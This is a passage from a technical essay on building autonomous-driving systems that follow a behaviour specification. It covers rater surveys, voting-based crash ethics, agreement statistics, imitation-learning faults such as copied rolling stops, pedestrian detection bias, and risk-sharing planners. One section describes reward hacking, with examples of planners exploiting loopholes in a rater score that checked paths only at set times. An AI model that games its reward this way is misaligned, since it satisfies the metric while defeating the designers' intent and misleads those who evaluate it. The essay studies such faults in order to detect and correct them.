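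The same team has since produced better evidence. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 professional ethicists and again found no effect of school. They also showed filmed scenes to 146 students, and a statistical comparison of the students' personal ratings favoured no effect of school by about 63 to 1. School probably matters little in stories like these, but that does not mean people agree, because groups can have the same average while their members differ widely. Pflanzer and colleagues report more variation within the schools than between them.

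In the follow-up, half the ethicists read the stories, only slightly adapted from the 2025 versions, and half watched them as video clips. Viewers rated drivers who obeyed the rule 1.7 points higher than those who broke it. Readers rated the obedient drivers 1.4 points lower, the reverse of what the philosophers had said a year earlier. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation. A carmaker would teach its cars to run yellow lights and stop signs if it trained them on the written answers, but to stop if it used the video answers.

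The philosophers also don't represent the public well. Two-thirds of the 274 were men, and most lived in North America. The researchers acknowledge this and want to survey taxi drivers, police officers and people in other countries. A larger and more varied sample would fix that problem, but the ratings would still not be driving instructions.

The driver's character had the most consistent influence across the follow-up's two studies, but a car has no character of the kind the stories describe, such as that of an abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that acceleration, braking and courtesy at junctions could play the same role, though they want to test this before recommending it. The stories also include how the drive ended, but a car must choose before there is an outcome. At 30 mph and 30 metres from the stop line, a car has to brake at about 3 metres per second squared to stop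 in time. Whether it should do so depends on the road surface and how closely the van behind is following, and ratings of a parent's kindness don't help assess either.

The studies are still useful to someone designing a survey, because they show which details sway people. A maker should show its raters the scene from outside, leave out the driver's life story and the outcome, and offer actions that differ in metres and seconds. It could also borrow two practices from the survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which collected preferences about self-driving cars. The survey avoided labels such as "first" and "left", which can nudge people towards one option, and asked participants for their confidence and reasons with each answer.

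### Votes on whom to spare

The Moral Machine, an online poll about unavoidable crashes, came before this work on everyday driving. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes had to kill one group or another. Participants tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned those answers into a rule that a car could apply. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people. They described each possible outcome by a list of numbers x, which recorded whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types, such as "pregnant woman", "male athlete" and "dog". From each voter's choices they estimated a set of weights β, one for each number on the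 list. The weights predict how likely voter i is to prefer outcome x to outcome z:

$$P_i(x\succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

Here Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers then averaged the weights of all N voters:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In a crash, the car would score each available outcome as $\hat\beta\cdot x$ and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that, for a model of this form, a wide class of voting rules would accept that outcome as the winner, so the car would not need to simulate a million votes in a split second.

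The reported accuracy of 98.2 per cent for choices between two outcomes is how often the averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models. It does not measure how well those models matched the voters, who had answered only about 14 questions each on average. In a test with artificial voters, accuracy was 84.3 per cent with 30 answers per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100.

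The list of types conflicts with the German ban on personal features because it distinguishes people by features such as age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the averaged weights give one point for each person spared, add 0.3 for a child and subtract 0.2 for an elderly person. The car then spares a child at 1.3 over an elderly man at 0.8, which the ban forbids however many people voted for it. If the maker deletes the weights for age, both score 1.0 and the vote no longer decides between them. Noothigattu and colleagues meant their system to run only after technical solutions and legal constraints had failed to settle the matter, and they questioned whether gender and profession should count at all.

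In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) later identified a problem with the averaging itself. In a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform views, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. By their formula, if the groups agree on half of all pairs, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputes. If they agree on only one pair in six, it wins about one dispute in eight. People can also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them, and whenever this reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. A maker that averages ratings of everyday driving has the same problem. If cyclists are a small part of the sample and disagree sharply with motorists about passing distances, their answers will barely affect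 the result.

### Principles written for a language model

Another approach is to write the values down and let a language model apply them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted 40 keywords from 131 Confucian and related texts and condensed them into ten principles, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. A language model applied the principles to 135 simulated traffic scenes, writing out its reasoning and an action for each. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, reviewed and corrected all 135 cases. When the model drove in a simulator, it received the three most similar cases at each step and chose whether to speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on.

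The table shows how often the car completed 30 steps without a collision under different guidance, with traffic getting denser from left to right.

| Guidance | Four lanes | Five lanes | Five lanes, denser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian principles | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| General safety rules | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Similar cases without principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |

The Confucian version drove more slowly relative to surrounding traffic, but caution alone doesn't explain its lead, since a version told simply to drive conservatively was slower still and crashed more often in the two denser settings. Oddly, in denser traffic the car crashed more often with general safety rules (the middle row) than with no principles at all. The wording of the guidance and the worked cases evidently matter a great deal, in ways that are hard to predict from reading them. Even the best version crashed in 28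 per cent of the densest runs. The scenes also contained only other vehicles, so the results don't show how much room a car guided by benevolence would give a cyclist.

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that a machine can learn values. They argue that respect for dignity cannot be reduced to "statistics about previous situations". They want experts to decide in advance which facts matter morally on a given kind of road, and engineers to build those decisions in as fixed parameters. This is a good argument against deriving values from data, but a weaker one against collecting data, because Evans and colleagues also want the car's behaviour to match the moral expectations of the people it affects, and someone has to find out what those are.

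### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two raters watch the same 200 clips of cars passing cyclists and mark each pass as acceptable or not. The numbers are invented.

| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 180 | 8 |
| Rater A: unacceptable | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 184 clips, or 92 per cent. But both call nearly everything acceptable, so they would agree on most clips even if they answered without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

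$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater marks 94 per cent of clips as acceptable and 6 per cent as unacceptable, so $p_e$ is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At least one rater objected to 20 of the passes, but both objected to only four. If each rater had marked half the clips as acceptable, the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

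Two annotators can agree on almost every case and still do no better than chance. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use what they know of a person's preferences, two annotators agreed on one question 97.75 per cent of the time. Chance alone would have produced 97.77 per cent, so kappa was slightly below zero. Dangerous passes are rare in most driving data, so carmakers will usually face the same problem. A low kappa shows that high raw agreement is no evidence that the raters can recognise the exceptions, though it does not prove that they were careless.

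### Accepting a dataset

A maker should settle the following checks before it trains on human judgements, and set the pass marks before it sees the results.

1. **Identify the raters.** The record should state how many there were, where they live, how the maker recruited and paid them, and whether they drive, cycle or walk. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences about chatbot answers, gives this kind of detail: 3,603 people in five countries, hired through a labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour. By contrast, the preferences behind *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a driving experiment, came from two people. The record should also separate human labels from the rest. For the 4,564 training pairs in DriveCritic, Song and colleagues either assumed that the human driver's path was better or had a language model choose. A dataset about passing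 cyclists fails this check if no cyclists rated it.

2. **Count the judgements per case.** Suppose 70 per cent of the public would accept a manoeuvre. A single rater chosen at random will give the minority answer 30 per cent of the time. The majority of ten raters will give it only about 5 per cent of the time, with a tie in another 10 per cent. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used ten people per scenario, drawn from a pool of 550, and let them answer "neutral", which they did 7 per cent of the time.

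3. **Measure agreement.** The maker should report kappa, or an equivalent for more than two raters, alongside the raw counts, for each type of scene and each group of raters. If kappa falls below the pass mark (0.6, say), someone should go through the disputed cases. Sometimes the instructions were unclear and the raters can try again. Sometimes people really do disagree, and then the choice belongs in the behaviour specification, where a regulator can see it.

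4. **Check rare scenes and places.** Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual situations, and only about 0.03 per cent qualified. A random sample of 10,000 clips would contain about three. Their dataset therefore concentrates on such scenes, with 4,021 segments of 11 types, including roadworks, cyclists and debris. Yet most of it comes from three cities, and the published expert ratings cover 479 segments, or about 44 for each type if they were evenly spread. A maker should set a minimum for every type of scene and every area in its operational design domain, and collect more where it falls short. Ratings will not reveal whether the car's cameras detect some pedestrians less reliably than others, which needs a separate test.

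5. **Keep a record of exclusions.** Cecchini and colleagues removed 339 of their 796 ethicists for incomplete answers, uniform answers or signs of automated responses. Pflanzer and colleagues concede that someone who gives the same answer throughout may simply hold a firm view. Dropping cases can matter more than dropping people. Song and colleagues discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, and when Sun and colleagues reused the test set they removed still more, leaving 862. This makes a benchmark cleaner, but it takes out the very cases in which a car most needs guidance. The maker should keep them, label them as disputed, and repeat its analysis with every excluded person and case put back. If the preferred action changes, the dataset is not ready for training.

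## Finding and removing unwanted learned behaviour

A car trained on a dataset that passes every check on its raters and coverage can still roll over stop lines. Training pushes a model to match the recordings or raise its score, and sometimes it does so in ways that break the behaviour specification. Engineers need to know what caused a fault before they try to remove it. For example, extra recordings help when a car ends up in situations the existing ones don't cover, but they reinforce a bad habit that most drivers share.

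### Copying common human faults

In imitation learning, the only measure of success is how close the model comes to the recorded driving. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, measure closeness by squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat a_t-a_t^*\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for the model's internal settings, $\hat a_t$ is its action at recorded moment t, $a_t^*$ is the driver's action and T is the number of moments. The formula does not include traffic law. Suppose that in 10,000 recordings of drivers at similar stop signs, 50 stop fully and 9,950 cross the line at 5 mph. The average speed, 4.975 mph, gives the smallest error, so the model learns to roll through.

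Tesla has released both written and learned versions of the rolling stop. It released the written version in October 2020 and recalled it in 2022. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a car to roll through a junction: the driver had enabled the function, the junction was an all-way stop, every road into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, the car was moving slowly, its view was clear enough, no relevant cars were nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists were nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped fully. Tesla first discussed the function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, on 10 January 2022, and decided ten days later to disable it.

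In August 2023, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive in a car running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software. Musk said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that the car slowed at one sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop completely. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Tesla's figure makes imitation of human drivers the most likely explanation for the crossing, though a single crossing doesn't prove it.

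Engineers could not remove this habit by switching off a function. In the example above, which uses Elluswamy's figure of 0.5 per cent, giving full stops half the weight in training would mean counting each one 199 times. Many of those 50 drivers probably stopped because somebody was crossing, so the model might learn to stop when somebody is crossing but still roll past signs at empty junctions.

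Comparing a car with other drivers cannot reveal a fault that it shares with them. In the *Article 39* dashboard supporting its application for European approval of FSD, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. It examined 708 samples in which the system was over the limit, and reports that in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases the car drove no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This is good evidence that the car speeds no more than the surrounding traffic. But under a specification that forbids exceeding the limit, all 708 samples are failures, except any in which the car misread the sign.

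Five people who used to label driving clips for Tesla told Reuters (2026) that the clips regularly showed FSD speeding and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence and makes no finding. These sources don't establish whether the cars learned to speed from drivers or whether Tesla's settings permit it. Labelling instructions are another possible source of bad habits. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that Tesla allegedly told labellers to disregard certain signs so that the car would drive more like a person.

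Developers can find faults a model has copied by scoring it against the rule it should follow. Planners that score well on other benchmarks can still break basic traffic rules, so *TrafficSignBench* (2026) scores them in simulation on 34 traffic signs, with an automatic checker for each.

Engineers can also use such checks during training. Dagda and colleagues turned parts of the Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority into logical rules. After learning to imitate recorded drivers, the model proposes several actions for each scene. An action scores +1 for each rule it satisfies and −1 for each rule it violates, and rules that don't apply don't count. The reward is the average score, plus 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied, minus the squared distance from the driver's action. Suppose all three rules apply and the recorded driver, at 0.6 of full throttle, breaks only the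 speed rule. Copying the driver earns (1 + 1 − 1)/3 + 0.03, or about 0.37. Easing off to 0.1 satisfies all three rules and earns 1.05, minus 0.25 for differing from the driver, or 0.80. Training therefore shifts the model towards easing off.

On simulator data held back from training, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent, cutting failures by about two-thirds. But the same kind of automatic check scored both the training and the test. It relies on a separate vision model for facts about the scene, so if that model misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply and the car isn't penalised for driving on. The priority check also tests only whether the car begins to slow down, not whether it stops in time.

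*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another limit of rewards. The paper notes: "Demonstrations record what happened, not what should have happened." A model trained on one recorded path per scene tends to generate only small variations on it. The researchers drew 128 paths per scene from each of four such models and kept the path that Waymo's expert ratings scored highest. For every model, these best paths still averaged less than the recorded human drivers' 8.13. Preference learning could not have taught these models a better manoeuvre, because they never generated one. When the researchers had their own model generate paths for eight different intentions, such as turning, changing lane or slowing down, the best of 128 averaged 9.14.

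### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

A model can also match good driving for the wrong reason. Researchers call this causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The best-known case in driving is the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car usually stays still for the next fraction of a second, so the model learns to treat low speed as a reason not to accelerate. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that a car with this fault is likely to get stuck once it has stopped.

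A model can learn the shortcut of repeating its last action because that action is usually still correct. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording holds ten frames a second, the driver's action is the same as in the previous frame 299 times out of 300. A model that always repeats its last action is right 99.7 per cent of the time but never pulls away. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes the result as a model that "stops well but cannot resume".

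The same mechanism can affect how a car treats people. Suppose most recordings of wide passes come from wide roads. The model may then base passing distance on road width, leaving a cyclist 1.8 metres on a wide road but only 1.1 metres on a narrow street, where the cyclist needs the space just as much. The average passing distance would still look acceptable, so checking it alone would miss the problem.

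An easy way to check a planner for causal confusion is to test it without camera input. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models can achieve competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and the navigation instruction. If a planner's score hardly falls without its cameras, the score can't show that the planner was responding to the road.

More data may not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that when the model's input already contains part of the answer, copying it solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of recordings makes copying a worse strategy. The remedies therefore change what the model receives or what it has to predict. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model whose designers randomly hid the car's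 past motion during training. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes another early remedy, making the model predict its own speed as an extra task. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) builds a model with two branches, one of which plans from the surroundings alone. *RedLight-VLA* gives more weight to rare moments such as moving off, and trains part of the model to report the state of the traffic light.

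Each remedy was made for one version of the problem, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that none has been shown to work on another. The remedies also have drawbacks. A car needs its own speed to judge when to brake, so a model that learns to ignore speed may move off properly at traffic lights and then stop too late.

### Drifting into scenes nobody recorded

Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car recovering from half a metre to one side. If a model trained on these recordings makes a small steering error, the car moves into a position that is rare in the recordings, where the model is likely to make a larger error. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the car outside the recorded range. The chance of this happening within a minute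 is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45 per cent, even though the model scores 99.9 per cent on the recordings.

Replaying recordings doesn't expose the fault, because after each frame the replay puts the car back where the human driver was. Engineers have to let the model drive in simulation, where each mistake affects what happens next. They can also start the car half a metre off its intended path, or too close to a cyclist, and measure whether it recovers.

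The standard remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, follows the same logic. The model drives, an expert states the right action in each situation it reached, and engineers add those answers to the data and retrain the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists several variants. DART disturbs the human driver's controls during recording so that the data includes recoveries. HG-DAgger saves expensive expert time by calling on the expert only in situations it predicts to be risky. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) widens the data more cheaply by also copying nearby cars, which may be turning or crossing while the recorded driver waits at a red light. However, nobody chose those drivers for their skill, so the data also includes their habits.

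Drift and causal confusion can look alike, and researchers have disagreed about which one explains particular failures. One check is to place the car in a situation that the recordings cover well, such as waiting at a light that has just turned green. If the car doesn't move, missing data is a poor explanation.

### Detecting some pedestrians less reliably

A car cannot give way to a child it has not detected. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and again found significant bias, particularly against children, as well as a gender difference at night. Performance was balanced across skin tones overall, but the gender difference at night shows why engineers should check each lighting condition separately.

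An average miss rate hides gaps between adults and children because most recorded pedestrians are adults. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 adults and 15 of 100 children. Its overall miss rate is 5.9 per cent, which is close to the 5 per cent rate for adults but far below the 15 per cent rate for children. With only 100 children in the test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their rate is wide, from about 9 to 23 per cent, but it excludes the adult rate.

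The next step is to find out why the detector does worse on children. Size may be one reason, since a 1.1-metre child at 26 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 40 metres. If the gap in detection disappears when engineers compare children and adults who appear the same size, training on more pictures of children may help little, and the car needs sharper cameras or a lower speed. If the gap remains, the training data is the likelier cause. Posture and concealment also matter, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses fairness by both. For example, a detector might do worse on children partly because parked cars hide more of a child's body than an adult's.

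Engineers can add recordings of children, give those recordings more weight, or lower the confidence at which the detector reports a person. Lowering the confidence is quickest, but the detector will also report more people who aren't there, and the car will brake for them. If an end-to-end system has no separate detector to test, engineers can put simulated adults and children in the same place and compare how far away the car is when it starts to slow.

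### Satisfying the reward instead of the intention

Reinforcement learning can introduce reward hacking, a fault that copying alone doesn't produce, in which the model finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing earlier work, calls a reward hackable when raising it can make the real result worse, and says that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. The typical sign is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure, such as the number of near misses, stops improving.

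*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed training environments, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. If a car earns points for every metre driven and learns to circle the block, engineers must rewrite the reward. They must fix the simulator if the car learns to drive through a parked van because simulated vans aren't solid.

Lu and colleagues found two loopholes in the rater score before they trained on it. The score checks a proposed path only at three and five seconds, so a car could swerve in between without losing points. They added checks at one, two and four seconds. The score also compares the path with up to three paths that experts have rated and keeps the best match, so a model could learn to aim for whichever highly rated path was easiest to reach. They replaced the best match with a weighted sum:

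$$\widetilde R_a=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\,y_p\,d_{p,a}$$

Here $y_p$ is the experts' rating of path p, $d_{p,a}$ measures how close the car is to that path at moment a, and τ sets how strongly the highest ratings dominate. The weights depend only on the experts' ratings, so the model cannot change them by steering. Suppose τ is 1 and experts rated one path 9 and another 6. If the car follows the second path exactly and stays far from the first, the best-match rule gives the car 6 points, but the weighted sum gives it 0.28 because the second path has 4.7 per cent of the weight.

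Closing these loopholes did not remove the need to test the model on unseen scenes. After training on 338 driving sequences, the model's score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on 100 sequences it had not trained on, and from 7.37 to 8.63 over all 438. If the overall score weights every sequence equally, the gain was about 1.5 on the training sequences and 0.5 on the others, so roughly two-thirds of the training gain did not carry over to unseen sequences.

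### Two raters and 200 collisions

It can be hard to tell which of these faults has occurred. *The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026 by a team at Stony Brook University, used preference learning to train a system for collisions that braking cannot prevent. The system chooses whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 scenarios, trained the system on 160 and tested it on the other 40. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The study involved no driving, real or simulated.

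A codebook supplied two sets of correct answers. The Kantian answer was always to keep course. The utilitarian answer was whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

Separately, two people with no formal training in these ethical theories looked at pairs of trajectories τ and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A reward model learned to give each action a score that would predict their choices. Adding up a trajectory's scores gives $\hat R(\tau)$, and the probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to B is

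$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)=\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_A)-\hat R(\tau_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that raters choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\big[\,y\log P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)+(1-y)\log\big(1-P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)\big)\big]$$

where y is 1 if the raters chose A and 0 if they chose B, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over all pairs. Choosing A costs 0.31 in this example, while choosing B costs 1.31, so an unexpected answer moves the scores more. The formula contains only differences between scores, which is why a preference model can rank two actions without establishing that either is acceptable.

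The driving policy then learned to maximise a weighted sum of three scores for each action it could take:

$$R=0.3\,B+0.7\,H+\lambda E$$

B is a base score for respecting fixed safety constraints, and H is the learned score from the preference model. E is a hand-written ethical penalty, which is off by default (λ = 0). Because H has more than twice the weight of B, the raters' preferences dominated. Suppose swerving left has a base score of 1 and a learned score of −0.5, while keeping course has −1 and 1.5. The weighted totals are −0.05 for swerving and 0.75 for keeping course, so the policy keeps course even though swerving scores higher on the safety constraints.

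After two million training steps, the policy matched the utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, according to the paper, it chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded, over minimising casualties. When the team trained on the environment's own reward instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The paper concludes that the model faithfully learned a human preference for self-sacrifice, and that this kind of training teaches ethics "as humans live it".

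The trained policy answered 17 of 40 scenarios correctly (42.5 per cent), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 58 per cent. A program that always answered "swerve left" would match half of the 200 labels. Forty scenarios are too few to establish whether the policy is worse than that program, or better than choosing among three actions at random.

The policy never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, which alone made it depart from the utilitarian answer in the 100 where that answer was left. A preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously make it avoid one side of the road. The paper also reports that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, with the learned reward levelling off while the true result kept getting worse. That fits poorly with the claim that the policy learned the raters' values faithfully.

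The Kantian run was meant to rule out a technical failure, but its correct answer was always the same, so a policy that ignored the scenario would have passed. The 90.3 per cent figure is a peak, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives it, so it probably comes from the training curve and not from the test that produced 42.5. The size of the difference still suggests that the trouble entered with the human feedback, but it doesn't show whether the raters, the reward model or the mixture of rewards was responsible.

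Two further runs could distinguish between these explanations. The team could replace the raters with a program that always prefers fewer casualties. If the policy still never swerved left, the raters would not be the cause. The team could also mirror every scenario. A preference for self-sacrifice should then switch sides, while a technical bias should still favour the right.

Even a faithful copy of these preferences would represent only two people, both recruited from a college population. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the team kept no statistics on agreement between the people who tested the codebook. Self-sacrifice counts as unwanted only if the specification tells the car to minimise casualties. A maker whose specification forbids steering harm towards bystanders would mark many of the same answers differently.

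### The order of diagnosis

A model's accuracy should be compared with that of a car that always makes the same choice. Suppose a car meets 1,000 vehicles waiting in side roads, and the specification requires it to give way to 100 of them. A car that never gave way would be right 90 per cent of the time, so a model that is right 91 per cent of the time is only slightly better.

**Engineers should break errors down by the action the car should have taken.** The model might be right in 890 of the 900 cases where it should carry on, but only 20 of the 100 where it should give way. Engineers should then split the 80 failures by type of road user, place and light, and establish whether the car failed to detect the waiting vehicle or detected it and drove on. NHTSA sought the same distinction when it investigated reports of FSD running red lights and using the wrong lanes. In *Information Request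 ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla what the system had perceived in each crash, whether that was accurate, and what response the system had planned.

To find which training signal causes an unwanted behaviour, engineers retrain the model with one signal removed at a time and everything else unchanged. They test the removal of the delay penalty, the human preferences and each source of recordings separately. If removing the delay penalty raises the rate at which the car gives way to 70 times out of 100, that penalty is the most likely cause. Each version needs several training runs because results vary by chance.

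In simulation, engineers change one detail of a scene and check whether the car acts differently. It should respond when a waiting van is moved further into the road, but not when the van is repainted. Hiding the car's own speed or its camera images tests for causal confusion. If the car does something that looks physically impossible, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a simple scripted controller can do it too, which would point to a bug in the simulator.

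Engineers can remove an unwanted learned behaviour by correcting the data, the reward or the model. Each type of correction has a characteristic side effect, and they should write a test for that side effect before making the change.

| Correction | What it can break | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Give more weight to drivers who gave way | The car stops for vehicles that have no need to pull out | Unnecessary stops, and how often other cars come up close behind |
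| Add expert answers for situations the car drifted into | The car picks up the expert's own habits | Rule checks on the expert's answers |
| Reduce the penalty for delay | The car dawdles or blocks a junction | Waiting times and queues behind the car |
| Raise the penalty for breaking a rule | The car avoids the places where the rule applies, or refuses to move | Completed journeys and choice of route |
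| Hide an input, such as the car's own speed | The car misjudges its braking distance | Stopping position at several speeds |
| Lower the threshold for detecting people | The car brakes for shadows and signs | False alarms per thousand miles |

These side effects are common. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some behaviours and worsened others. One of them said the distance between driver interventions went "up and down like the stock market".

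After any correction, engineers should rerun the checks for the whole specification, including the parts that already worked. They also need to test the model on scenes that nobody has used to diagnose or repair it. If they keep adjusting the model against the same 1,000 side roads, it will eventually do well on those roads, and the score will no longer indicate how it behaves on other roads.

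## Putting fixed rules around the learned system

Even after repair and retesting, a learned driving policy may propose passing a cyclist at 1.1 metres on a street that nobody simulated. Fixed rules are meant to handle such cases. Goodall wanted the rules in place before a network learned anything, but a maker can also add them to a trained policy. They can go in four places.

| Where the rule sits | What it does | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
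|---|---|---|---|
| A cost during training | Penalises risky actions while the policy learns | At best, a limit on average risk in the training scenes | Any single drive |
| A filter on proposed paths | Discards paths that break a rule | No detected violation reaches the steering or brakes | What to do if no path survives |
| A monitor that triggers replanning | Scores current behaviour and requests a new plan when a score drops | The planner reconsiders | Whether the new plan is better |
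| A separate conventional planner | Takes over when the learned policy fails a check | Engineers can inspect the logic now driving the car | Whether the handover is safe |

A penalty used in training changes the policy itself. Filters, monitors and backup planners act on the policy's output, so a maker can keep them unchanged when it retrains the model.

### A formula for sharing risk

A guardrail that weighs one person's risk against another's needs a formula. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) provides an early one that later researchers have reused. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, angle and area of impact, but not on age or gender. Mass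 matters a great deal because the lighter party in a collision undergoes more of the change in velocity. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's share is 94 per cent and the car's is 6 per cent.

The planner first sets aside every path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path exists. In the paper's example, this keeps the car behind a group of cyclists. It then compares the remaining paths on comfort, travel time and a risk cost:

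$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk across all road users, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. $J_M$ is the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. $J_R$ discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, though never to zero. The weights w set how much each term counts.

Here is the effect of the first two terms on an invented choice between two paths, with risks in thousandths and equal weights.

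| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupants | 1 | 3 |
| Risk to an oncoming driver | 2 | 4 |
| Risk to a cyclist | 6 | 3 |
| Average risk | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Average difference between pairs | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Path A has the lower average risk, but the planner takes path B because the cyclist no longer carries most of it.

Because of the equality term, the formula can fail to penalize a path that raises some people's risk and lowers nobody's. If the cyclist's risk is 3 and the other two people's risks are 1 each, the formula's sum is 3.0. If all three risks are 3, the sum is still 3.0, even though the risk to two people has tripled. With a slightly larger weight on equality, the planner would choose the path with the higher risks. A maker that uses this formula should add a check that rejects any path on which somebody is worse off and nobody is better off.

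Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that counted only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than under the selfish planner, while the risks to the car were similar. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited less when measured by the harm from simulated collisions, but there were few collisions. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. That term is also the most contentious because, as the researchers acknowledge, a planner cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

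The paper leaves the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public debate. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* could inform that debate because it presents a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to the car and minimising the risk to any other road user.

### Risk as a cost during training

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, put three of these terms (average risk, inequality and worst harm) into reinforcement learning. They used a method called safe reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward for good driving separate from the cost of risk. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J whose expected cost D stays below a limit η:

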